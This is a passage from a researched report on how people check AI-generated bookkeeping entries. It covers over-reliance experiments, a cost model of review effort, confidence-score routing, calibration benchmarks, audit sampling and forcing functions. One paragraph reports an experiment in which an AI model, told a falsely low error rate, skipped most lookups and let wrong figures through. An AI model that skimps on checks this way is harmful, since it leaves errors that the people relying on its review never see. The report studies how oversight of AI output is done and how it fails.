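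| A real value from the wrong cell, for another year or category | An amount taken from the wrong line of an invoice | About 77% |
| A value that the rules exclude | An asset recorded as an expense | 31% |

The 31% detection rate is most relevant to an AI that mainly chooses accounts. It is probably too low for a trained bookkeeper, because the participants were online workers with no particular knowledge of emissions accounting, and it is based on very few tables. Still, the participants missed more than two-thirds of the errors that required applying the rules, even though they could see the rules as they worked.

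People also mistook a correct figure for an error. Recognizing that the suggested figure was correct required knowing about two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. In bookkeeping, a false alarm like this could lead someone to replace a correct entry with a wrong one.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right value. This second group flagged fewer figures, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms.

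In a simple comparison, people who had to supply the value were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%. A regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes toward AI and time spent found no change in accuracy. Neither analysis found that the extra work made people less accurate overall, though the paper's abstract presents it as a problem. The extra work did change which mistakes people made, and a business that cares more about missed errors than false alarms would be worse off. QuickBooks, Ramp and Digits also require a replacement, like the more demanding version.

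The chance of a bonus made no clear difference to how well participants did. Half of them could earn £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. In the maze experiments, by contrast, a higher reward for each correct answer reduced over-reliance. This may be because people can solve a maze with more effort, whereas effort may not help someone who doesn't understand the emissions rules. The bonus was also small, and most people could expect not to win it.

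In one experiment, the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to test whether an early impression would last. It didn't last, since the two groups performed about equally on the remaining seven tables. But three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind about AI, so the result may not apply to a bookkeeper who has seen a thousand correct entries.

Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than demographics. Some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Among them, the skeptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who favored AI, though they also flagged more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those who favored AI.

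Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so skeptical reviewers were right more often than they would be with ordinary books. In a month with 2,000 entries and 60 errors, a skeptic who flagged 20% of the correct entries would raise 388 false alarms. These results therefore don't establish that a business should have its most skeptical employee approve entries.

The time people spent on a suggestion was a poor guide to whether they had noticed a problem. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. After the regression accounted for other differences, slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Logging the time reviewers spend on each entry would therefore help identify those who aren't reading at all, but would be little help in judging the others.

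Beck and colleagues used only ten tables, with many wrong figures, so they could not test whether people miss more errors when they are tired or when errors are rare. Their participants missed errors even without these disadvantages. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people made because an AI had supposedly proposed the answer.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

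To isolate the effect of the source, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed identical work under different labels to 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10 and was told that either a colleague or an AI had given the grade. A list stated which of the answer's five parts were correct. Four were correct in one version, making the fair grade 8, and only one was correct in the other, making it 2.

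The teachers then entered the grade they thought the student deserved. The table shows how far they were from the fair grade on average.

| Grade shown | Label: colleague | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Three points too high | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too low, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they believed an AI had made it. The raw difference was 0.20 points. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.30 points, the basis for their headline figure of 22%. When the grade was too high, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

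The label mattered less than one might expect from that headline. Even teachers who thought a colleague had given the grade ended up well over a point from the fair one, although the list made the fair grade easy to work out. The grade already on the page seems to have pulled their answers toward it, whoever they thought had given it. The experiment had no group that graded from scratch, so it can't measure that pull exactly. But it suggests that much of the risk in bookkeeping comes from showing the reviewer a completed entry, and that presenting the AI as a junior colleague would not remove that risk.

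The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, so they are weak grounds for choosing reviewers. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people comfortable with software will be better at catching its mistakes.

It is less clear why the direction of the error mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence, and in their statistical analysis, how able teachers thought the AI was accounts for much of the effect. Yet the teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions. If strictness does earn trust, an entry that looks cautious might do the same in bookkeeping. For example, recording the printer as an immediate expense lowers this year's profit, which a reviewer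 could mistake for prudence.

### What accountants do with uncertain entries

Evidence from accountants at work comes mainly from Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who also reported the 7.5-day reduction in closing time. They surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms that used one company's AI-based software.

Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*, an economist's commentary that quotes the working paper at length. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their working time on data entry (about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week) and more on talking to clients and on quality assurance. Some of the time AI saves may therefore go back into checking.

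AI use was also associated with a 12% increase in the number of ledger accounts firms used. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. More detail makes a report more useful if the entries are right. But the software also has more accounts to confuse, so the increase isn't evidence of fewer errors.

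Senior accountants tended to step in when the AI was uncertain, and the junior staff who accepted even those suggestions seem to have relied on it too much. According to CFO Dive, Choi and Xie say that less experienced accountants may also use the AI's suggestions too little, which reduces their gains as well. Both problems could come from not knowing when to trust the software.

Experienced accountants also used the AI more for categorizing transactions and less for accruals, which fits the benchmark results, where accruals were the hardest category for the leading models. But experience may not help much in doubtful cases. MIT Sloan reports that accountants still tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction.

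None of these figures measures how often reviewers catch errors. An accountant who overrides a low-confidence entry may be correcting an error or replacing a right answer, and may never notice an error with a high confidence score. How useful the scores are for choosing what to check depends on how well they pick out wrong entries, which is a separate question.

The productivity figures also need caution because the firms chose to use AI, as the trial's registration, *Human + AI in Accounting*, acknowledges. Firms that adopt new software early may already have been faster or better organized. Choi and Xie planned an experiment with about 300 accountants partly to address this. In their early pilot, they randomly assigned who used AI, and the AI group still did better, so the benefit is probably not all due to which firms signed up. An AI that is usually right can raise average accuracy even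 if people rarely catch its mistakes.

### When auditors discount an AI

Some experiments with auditors suggest the opposite. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors gave less weight to evidence from their firm's AI system than to the same evidence from a human specialist, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the research, reports that the experiment involved 170 audit seniors from the Big Four firms, with about four years' experience on average. They considered an invented bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that customers may not repay. The audit firm's evidence suggested the bank had set aside too little and overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers were confident in their figure and did not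 want to change it.

Some auditors believed the firm's evidence came from human specialists, and others believed it came from an AI. The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property behind its loans. The table shows the average increase the auditors proposed to the allowance, in millions of dollars.

| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from AI | Evidence from human specialists |
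|---|---|---|
| Market data, applied in a uniform way | 11.2 | 19.8 |
| The judgment of its loan officers | 19.9 | 22.1 |

Auditors discounted the AI only when the bank's method looked systematic. When the bank relied on its loan officers' judgment, the difference between the sources could easily be due to chance. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered the source or the bank's method, and the combined pattern is no longer statistically significant when those people are included.

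These results may be compatible with over-reliance. In the audit case, the accounts already contained the bank's figure, and the AI's output conflicted with it. An auditor who doubted the AI could leave the existing figure largely alone. In bookkeeping, the figure already on the screen is the AI's, and a reviewer who doubts it has to find a better one. People who tend to leave things as they are would discount the AI in the first setting and accept its errors in the second. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it is a reason not to assume that auditors who distrust AI will review its entries carefully.

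Trust may also depend on how reviewers feel about their own skills. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which highly experienced auditors wrote about either their weakest or their strongest professional skills, then received a specialist's advice on a client's estimate. Auditors who wrote about their weakest skills, which often included data analysis and IT, discounted the advice when the specialist had relied heavily on AI, while those who wrote about their strengths did not. The advice always reached the same conclusion, so its quality does not explain the difference.

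### How much checking is worth the time

A reviewer who barely looks at the entries may be trusting the AI too much. They may also have judged, correctly, that more checking would cost more than it saved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model for telling these cases apart, based on mathematics that US Navy analysts developed in the 1940s for searching an area. It uses five quantities, which apply to a ledger as follows:

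- q is the AI's error rate.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking an entry.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error if there is one.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- c is the number of minutes that an escaped error costs later, whoever has to deal with it.

If an entry is wrong, the chance of finding the error within V minutes is

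detection = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Reviewers find errors fastest in the first minutes of checking. A reviewer who checks for κ minutes finds 63% of the errors, and one who checks for twice as long finds 86%.

At the start, each minute of checking has about a q/κ chance of finding an error, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking is worth starting only if the expected saving exceeds the minute spent, so q must exceed κ/(c − R). Above this threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(q(c − R)/κ).

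Suppose that finding an error takes one minute on average, repairing it takes two, and 3% of the entries are wrong. If each missed error leads to 30 minutes of lost time, checking saves time only when the error rate is above 1/28, or 3.6%, so the reviewer should approve everything unchecked. If each missed error leads to 120 minutes of lost time, the threshold falls to 1/118, or 0.85%, and the reviewer should spend about 1.26 minutes on each entry.

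For 2,000 entries, that comes to 42 hours of checking. The reviewer finds 43 of the 60 errors, and the business saves about 42 hours after subtracting the time spent on checking and repairs. At the pace of the customer in Xero's announcement, about a second per entry, the formula gives a detection rate of 1.7%, or one error out of 60.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends as much on how long it takes as on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a missed error wastes 120 minutes, and κ, the time to check an entry, rises from one minute to five because the receipts are in somebody's email. Checking then saves time only if more than 4.2% of entries are wrong, so at a 3% error rate it takes more time than it saves.

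The table applies the model to 2,000 entries, varying the AI's error rate while keeping κ at one minute, R at two and c at 120.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time per entry | Detection rate | Errors made | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.96 minutes | 86% | 120 | 17 |
| 3% | 1.26 minutes | 72% | 60 | 17 |
| 1.5% | 0.57 minutes | 44% | 30 | 17 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 10 | 10 |

As the AI improves, a sensible reviewer checks less and catches a smaller share of its errors. The number of errors missed stays the same until checking is no longer worth the effort at all, so better software speeds up the work before it makes the books more accurate. A low detection rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless.

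All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. A reviewer who believes it is 1.5% when it is really 3% spends 0.57 minutes on each entry instead of 1.26 and seems more efficient, but misses 34 errors instead of 17. Once the time those errors take up later is counted, the business loses about 10 hours a month. Believing the rate was 6% would waste only about 6 hours, so overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it.

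Bookkeepers are likely to underestimate the error rate, because they see only the errors they catch. Suppose a reviewer starts with the right figure of 3%, then assumes each month that the AI's error rate equals the share of entries they corrected the month before. In the first month they find 72% of the errors, so they conclude the rate is about 2.2%. They check less in the second month, find fewer errors and lower their estimate again. With the numbers above, they stop checking in the eighth month, although the AI has not improved. This example extends Lijo's model and is not based on observing real bookkeepers, who may well hear about some missed errors from clients or the bank reconciliation.

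The model leaves out false alarms and treats every error as equally hard to find. In a real ledger, κ might be a few seconds for a transfer labeled as income and far longer for a printer purchase with no receipt. Nobody appears to have measured κ for bookkeeping.

Lijo tested some of the predictions, but on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up the originals one at a time. Its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, the model caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

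Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so errors escaped because it had not looked. When it knew the true error rate, it checked either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of reviews, rather than adjusting its effort gradually as the formula predicts. The experiment supports the prediction that misplaced trust makes a reviewer faster and less accurate, at least for one AI model that had been told what its mistakes would cost, whereas a bookkeeper has to guess both that cost and the error rate.

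## Choosing which entries to check

In the time model above, a careful review of 2,000 entries took 42 hours, more than a normal working week. A business that can't spend that long can check fewer entries in two ways. To find errors, it can route entries by confidence score, sending a person only those with low scores. It can also check a random sample after approval, mainly to measure how many errors are left.

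### What routing leaves unseen

The software posts every entry that scores at or above a threshold and sends the others to a reviewer, as Digits does. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines two measures for such systems. Coverage is the share of items the system accepts without review. Selective risk is the average loss among those items, which here is their error rate. A low selective risk means little unless the coverage is also known, because software that posted only the studio's rent would almost always be right but would save the reviewer only one entry a month.

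Suppose the AI again makes 60 errors in 2,000 entries, and the software posts 1,600 entries without review and sends the other 400 to a reviewer. If 36 of the errors are among those 400, the scores are fairly informative, because 9% of the reviewed entries are wrong, compared with 1.5% of the rest. A reviewer who detects half of the 36 errors misses 18, and another 24 are in the entries nobody reviewed, so 42 errors remain. Reviewing all 2,000 entries at the same detection rate would leave 30.

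That comparison may be unfair to routing, because a reviewer with 400 entries to check can read each one more carefully. To match the full review, the reviewer would have to catch 30 of the 36 routed errors, a detection rate of 83%. In general, routing matches the full review when the reviewer's detection rate equals the full review's rate divided by r, the share of errors that reach the reviewer. If the routed entries held fewer than half of the errors, even a perfect reviewer could not match a full review that catches half.

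A smaller pile should help because errors are three times as common in it, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. In the earlier signal detection example, raising the error rate from 3% to 9% lowers the best cutoff from 2.66 to 2.27 and raises the detection rate from 63% to 77%. The higher detection rate isn't enough by itself to match a full review, since the reviewer would catch about 28 of the 36 routed errors, compared with 38 of all 60 in a full review.

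Extra time per entry makes more difference. In Lijo's model, with the same times as before (an average of one minute to find an error, two minutes to repair it and 120 minutes lost if it escapes), a reviewer who knows that 9% of the routed entries are wrong should spend about 2.4 minutes on each. That takes 16 hours and catches 91% of the routed errors, leaving 27 errors across all 2,000 entries. If the reviewer spread the same 16 hours evenly over all the entries, 37 errors would remain. Routing is therefore better when review time is short and fixed, provided that the reviewer spends the saved time on the routed entries.

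In the same model, a better use of the score is to decide how long to spend on each entry, which saves time without hiding any. If the reviewer spends 2.4 minutes on each low-scoring entry and 0.6 minutes on each of the others, the review takes 31 hours and leaves 17 errors. Giving every entry equal time leaves the same number of errors but takes 42 hours. In practice, reviewers may not respond to scores this way, since junior accountants often accepted even suggestions marked as uncertain.

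### Calibration and confident errors

Confidence scores, like auditors' judgments, can be well or badly calibrated. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) write in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that a model that assigns a probability of 80% should be correct 80% of the time.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for routing. If an AI gave every entry a score of 97% and 97% of the entries were right, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but would give no reason to check one entry before another. To be useful for routing, scores must also be lower for wrong entries than for right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right entry has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

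If reviewers check only low-confidence entries, they miss the errors an AI makes with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which examines AI models that grade answers, therefore measures the share of each model's errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9. If the share is low, most of the errors can reach a reviewer who checks only the answers below that level. But the share may also be low because the model is rarely confident about anything, in which case the reviewer still has to check most of its answers.

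The wrong entries for the studio's hosting payments would probably get high confidence scores, because a score based on past treatment would start high and might rise with each error. A reviewer is more likely to see the printer entry, because $4,300 is an unusual amount for that shop.

Some software routes entries by how familiar they are. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) describes SpendSide, a product that assigns purchases to categories. It first looks for exact matches in the customer's existing evidence, such as earlier coded purchases, and uses a model only for the rest. In one month, reviewers acted on 1,084 of the model's suggestions and accepted 32.4% unchanged. The software left about 12,000 of 920,927 purchases without a code because there wasn't enough evidence to choose one. Gupta founded the company behind SpendSide, and nobody independent checked these figures.

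Gupta also tested models on public purchasing records, where new descriptions were much harder to code. On California's purchase orders, the best of the simpler models was right 56.0% of the time for descriptions it had seen in training and 31.9% for new ones. Familiar descriptions were still risky because California's buyers often gave identical descriptions different codes, so no system that read only the description could have exceeded 79.4% accuracy. Similarly, the shop's name on the printer payment could appear on other payments that need different codes.

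### How well AI confidence tracks accuracy

Michael and colleagues asked 11 language models to state their confidence in answers to several kinds of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they were 34.2% confident, while the true probability was 9.6%. This is a problem for choosing which entries to check, because the difficult entries that most need review would have the most inflated scores. Still, higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, so the scores contained useful information.

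Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and guessing among the four options while always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

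Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation. An accounting company that switched to a cheaper model could therefore weaken its routing as well as its accuracy, and should test both.

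A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect information inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy in the models it studied, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated figure to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence to particular parts of two models and reduced it by intervening there.

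*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing which of a model's answers to financial questions a person should check. When the person could check 20% of the answers, choosing them with a probe that read the model's internal state caught more errors than using the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. The gain was 7.5 percentage points for one small model and 12.0 for another. Using such a probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually lack.

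The evidence closest to bookkeeping comes from *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), which tested a classifier on a small business's bank transactions. It chose the right category 73.5% of the time overall and 90.4% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.8. In the more confident half of the transactions, 88.6% were right, so a reviewer would have had to read the other half to see about 78% of the errors. Current bookkeeping software is more accurate, but that doesn't guarantee that its confidence scores separate right from wrong any better.

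Routing can work much better than this. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a system that passes a page for lighter review only if every field has confidence of at least 0.99. Of the 2,702 pages that passed in one test, 19 were wrong, and 97.2% of all wrong pages went to full review. For owners' details, though, only 0.6% of pages passed, so the scores saved almost no reviewing. The land records also had an advantage over bank transactions, because the answer was written on the page.

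### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, a company needs entries whose correct treatment it already knows. It sorts them by score and finds the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among entries scoring above it within a target. It should then test that threshold once on different entries, because a threshold chosen for its results on one set will usually do somewhat worse on another. For the land records, a threshold that gave 99% accuracy on the first set of pages gave 98.7% on the second.

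Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, examines a common version of this method. It picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(1 + wrong entries at or above the threshold) / (1 + all entries at or above the threshold) ≤ target

Suppose the target is 1% and 400 of the test entries score 0.95 or higher. If three of them are wrong, the formula gives 4/401, just under 1%, and the company can use 0.95. If four are wrong, it gives 5/401, about 1.25%, and the company has to try a higher threshold. Because the formula adds 1 to both the number of errors and the number of entries, a company can't rely on a handful of entries. Even with no errors, it needs at least 99 entries at or above the threshold to meet a 1% target.

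Gurram tried the method on fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from receipts, with a target error rate of 10%. This was a hard case because fewer than half of the extracted fields were correct. The average error rate came out slightly above the target, and about half of the trials exceeded it. When a flexible scoring model learned from the same receipts used to set the threshold, the error rate averaged 12.7%, and 95% of the trials exceeded the target. Using separate receipts for the two steps brought the average back under 10%, although nearly half of the trials still exceeded the target. The strictest method Gurram tested gives a proper statistical guarantee for new documents, but it accepted only 6% of the fields and left the rest for a person to review.

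Round scores are also a problem because, if the AI gives hundreds of entries a score of exactly 95%, a threshold must accept all of them or none. Michael and colleagues found that ordinary chat models stated their confidence as a round number in 91% of their answers to the questions about age at death.

A stricter threshold also sends more correct entries to the reviewer. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) tested a system that assigns industry codes. Raising its threshold from 0.60 to 0.85 increased the accuracy of the codes it assigned from 91% to 96%, but reduced recall, roughly the share of cases that received the right code automatically, from 60% to about 30%.

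Once reviewers check only the entries below a confidence threshold, the business stops learning about the entries above it. A new supplier or a new model could double the error rate among those entries without the reviewer noticing. To detect this, somebody has to check some of the entries that the software was confident about.

### How auditors draw a sample

Auditors have long judged large sets of records by checking a sample. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard, requires selecting the sample so that every item has a chance of being chosen. To check bookkeeping, the checker would get the receipt for each selected entry and choose the account without seeing the AI's choice. If the checker can't find a receipt or other suitable evidence, the standard requires counting the entry as an error. Otherwise, people could improve the result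 by skipping the entries that are hardest to check.

In random sampling, the checker numbers the entries from 1 to 2,000 and has a computer draw, say, 60 of them at random. The sample's error rate is the best estimate for the whole ledger, so one error in 60 suggests about 33 in 2,000. In systematic sampling, a variation on this, the checker picks a random starting point among the first 50 entries and then takes every 50th entry. This can mislead if the ledger has a pattern that repeats every 50 entries.

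In stratified sampling, the checker divides the entries into groups, samples each group separately and adds up the results. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't accept sampling risk, such as one large enough to cause a serious misstatement by itself. Suppose 40 of the month's entries exceed $2,000. The checker examines all 40 and finds the $4,300 printer in the wrong account. The checker then samples 98 of the other 1,960 entries, or one in 20, and finds a misclassified $90 train ticket. Multiplying $90 by 20 gives an estimated $1,800 of errors among the smaller entries, and adding the $4,300 printer brings the estimate for the whole ledger to $6,100.

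A business that routes entries could use the 1,600 automatically posted entries as one of its groups. With 24 errors among them, a random sample of 200 would include three on average and would miss all 24 less than one time in 20.

Monetary-unit sampling selects individual dollars rather than entries. Suppose the month's 2,000 entries add up to $400,000 and the checker wants 80 selections. Dividing $400,000 by 80 gives an interval of $5,000. The checker picks a random starting point within the first $5,000, counts through the ledger in steps of $5,000, and examines the entry that contains each selected dollar. Larger entries are more likely to be examined, and any entry of $5,000 or more is certain to be.

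| Entry | Chance of selection in a random sample of 80 | Chance of selection with 80 monetary units |
|---|---|---|
| $4,300 printer | 4% | 86% |
| $310 hosting payment | 4% | 6.2% |
| $90 train ticket | 4% | 1.8% |

Monetary unit sampling suits a business that cares more about errors in large entries than in small ones, and it gives its result in dollars. In an example from HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, the auditor concludes with 95% confidence that the error in an account is at most $28,702.70, just below the $29,000 the auditor can tolerate. HighBond warns users to calculate the sample size first, because guessing it can make the conclusion invalid. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which covers audits of US federal agencies, generally advises auditors to consult a specialist when the statistics get complex. A small business can avoid most of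 that complexity by checking every large entry and a random sample of the rest.

### What a clean sample proves

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the ledger has none, but it does limit how many there are likely to be. If a share p of the entries is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen entries are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

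(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean entries, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%. With 60 it is about 5%, which agrees with an example in the PCAOB's AS 2315. In that example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate may be satisfied if none of 60 items fail, but perhaps not if two or more do. If the checker finds one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the limit for 300 entries rises to 1.6%.

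Lijo uses this calculation to work out when a person could stop checking an AI. In the earlier example, the person would need to find 352 error-free entries in a row to show that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold.

The formula assumes that the checker recognizes every error in the sample. If the checker detects only a share d of them, the formula limits p × d rather than p, and the limit on the error rate becomes 3/(n × d). If a checker who detects half of the errors finds none in 300 entries, the limit is 2% rather than 1%. If 30 errors remained among the 2,000 entries after approval, that checker would find nothing wrong in a sample of 300 about one time in ten.

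Even the 2% limit assumes that the checker is equally likely to notice each error. If a checker always catches swapped digits but never realizes that hosting belongs under cost of sales, the sample gives a limit of 1% for swapped digits and no limit for misclassified hosting. A larger sample wouldn't help this checker find the hosting errors, but someone who knows the business would be more likely to notice them.

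Sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose only four of the 2,000 entries are wrong, but each is serious. The chance that a random sample of 60 includes none of them is

(1,940 × 1,939 × 1,938 × 1,937) / (2,000 × 1,999 × 1,998 × 1,997) = 88.5%

The sample has only an 11.5% chance of including any of the four errors. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to check more than half of the ledger.

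### Clustered errors and omissions

The 3/n rule still works when AI errors come in groups, as long as the checker draws individual entries at random from the whole ledger. Grouped errors do matter if the checker takes entries in batches, such as all the payments to 30 suppliers. Ten payments to one supplier may all be right or all be wrong for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated entries.

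Statisticians describe the loss with a design effect and divide the sample size by it. Gurram estimated design effects of 1.84 to 2.45 for fields from the same document. If the design effect is 2, a sample of 300 clean entries counts as 150, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 2%. If the checker also detects only half of the errors, the limit rises to 4%. Clustering also makes it risky to apply one month's result to the next, because a single new rule can add many errors at once.

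But finding one error is more useful when errors are clustered. ASA 530 suggests that an auditor who notices a common feature among errors may examine every item that shares it. If the four rare errors all came from one faulty rule, the chance of finding any would still be 11.5%, but finding one could lead the checker to the other three. The studio's hosting error recurs every month, so monthly samples of 60 from 2,000 entries would have a 31% chance of including it at least once in a year.

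Sampling the ledger, like approving entries, can't reveal an omission. The PCAOB advises auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items. To look for unrecorded bills, for instance, an auditor can examine payments made after the end of the period. The studio's checker could look through January's payments for any that were for December, which would reveal the missing $400 electricity bill.

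### Flagged cases and ordinary review

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) gives an idea of how much a review can lose by relying only on what software flags. SNAP is the US program that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to cover part of the cost of the benefits if their payment error rate, measured in dollars, reaches 6%. Chohlas-Wood simulated ways of checking cases before payment, using federal records of errors that state auditors had found in a random sample of households.

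In one approach, an AI flagged discrepancies in the case file and a reviewer checked each flag. In another, a statistical model ranked cases by risk and a reviewer searched chosen parts of each case, such as earned income, without flags. A combined approach started with the flags and then used ordinary review for cases without any. The simulation assumed that an AI could flag wages that a caseworker had copied incorrectly from a pay stub, but not income from a job the household had never mentioned. Ordinary review could find both.

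Checking a flag took five minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check took ten minutes for each part of a case and succeeded half the time. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the limit each approach could bring below it.

| Approach | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Ordinary review in order of risk | 25 |
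| AI flags, then ordinary review of unflagged cases | 26 |

In California, using flags alone quickly brought the error rate below 6%, while ordinary review took about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, reviewers using flags alone ran out of errors they could detect before the rate reached the target. Where ordinary review and combined review both reached the target, ordinary review typically took about seven times as much staff time. Flags therefore saved time but missed some errors that ordinary review caught.

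More reliable flags helped only a little. When the AI flagged all the errors it could in principle detect, rather than 80% of them, flags alone were enough in 21 jurisdictions. When Chohlas-Wood instead assumed that the AI also had the information needed to detect unreported income, flags alone were enough in 27. Choosing cases for ordinary review at random, rather than by risk, changed the cost but not which errors a complete review could correct.

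The simulation used no real AI, and Chohlas-Wood created the flags from errors already in the records. Chohlas-Wood also assumed the difference between what flags and ordinary review could find. The auditors who found the errors had interviewed households again and collected new information, and a ten-minute check might not uncover an undisclosed job half of the time. The simulation shows how much such a difference would matter, but not how large it is in practice.

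In bookkeeping, a confidence score likewise depends on the information the software has. A random check can find errors the score misses, but only if the checker looks beyond that information, for example by opening the receipt or asking the owner what the studio bought. The SNAP reviewers had an advantage over someone sampling a ledger because they examined whole households and could ask what was missing. A bookkeeper could do something similar by choosing a few suppliers at random and asking each for a statement of every bill it sent.

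Under the combined approach, reviewers checked only the flagged part of a case, so they missed other errors in the same case. An alternative that also searched the unflagged parts of those cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, but usually at a higher cost. A bookkeeper who opens an entry because the software flagged its date should therefore check the account as well.

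## Changes to the review task that affect how many errors are caught

The reviewer usually sees each entry with the account already filled in and a button to approve it. Software companies could instead show the receipt first, hide the AI's choice until the reviewer has made one, or replace the button with questions. Researchers have tested some of these changes on auditors and others on students or online workers, but no one appears to have tested any of them on bookkeepers approving an AI's entries.

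### Showing the receipt before the AI's answer

In the printer example, the reviewer would first see the bank line and the receipt. The software would show the AI's answer, "office supplies", only after the reviewer had read them or picked an account. This would remove the influence of an answer already on the page, which seems to have kept the Greek teachers close to a wrong grade.

Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. Their forcing functions, such as having people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, reduced over-reliance more than explanations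 did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods all failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites research in which people shown only part of an AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people shown no explanation, though showing the complete solution worked better still.

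Hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided therefore isn't reliably useful by itself, since it gives the reviewer no new facts. Showing the receipt does, but reading each one for ten seconds adds more than five hours to a month with 2,000 entries, and it can't help with entries that have no receipt.

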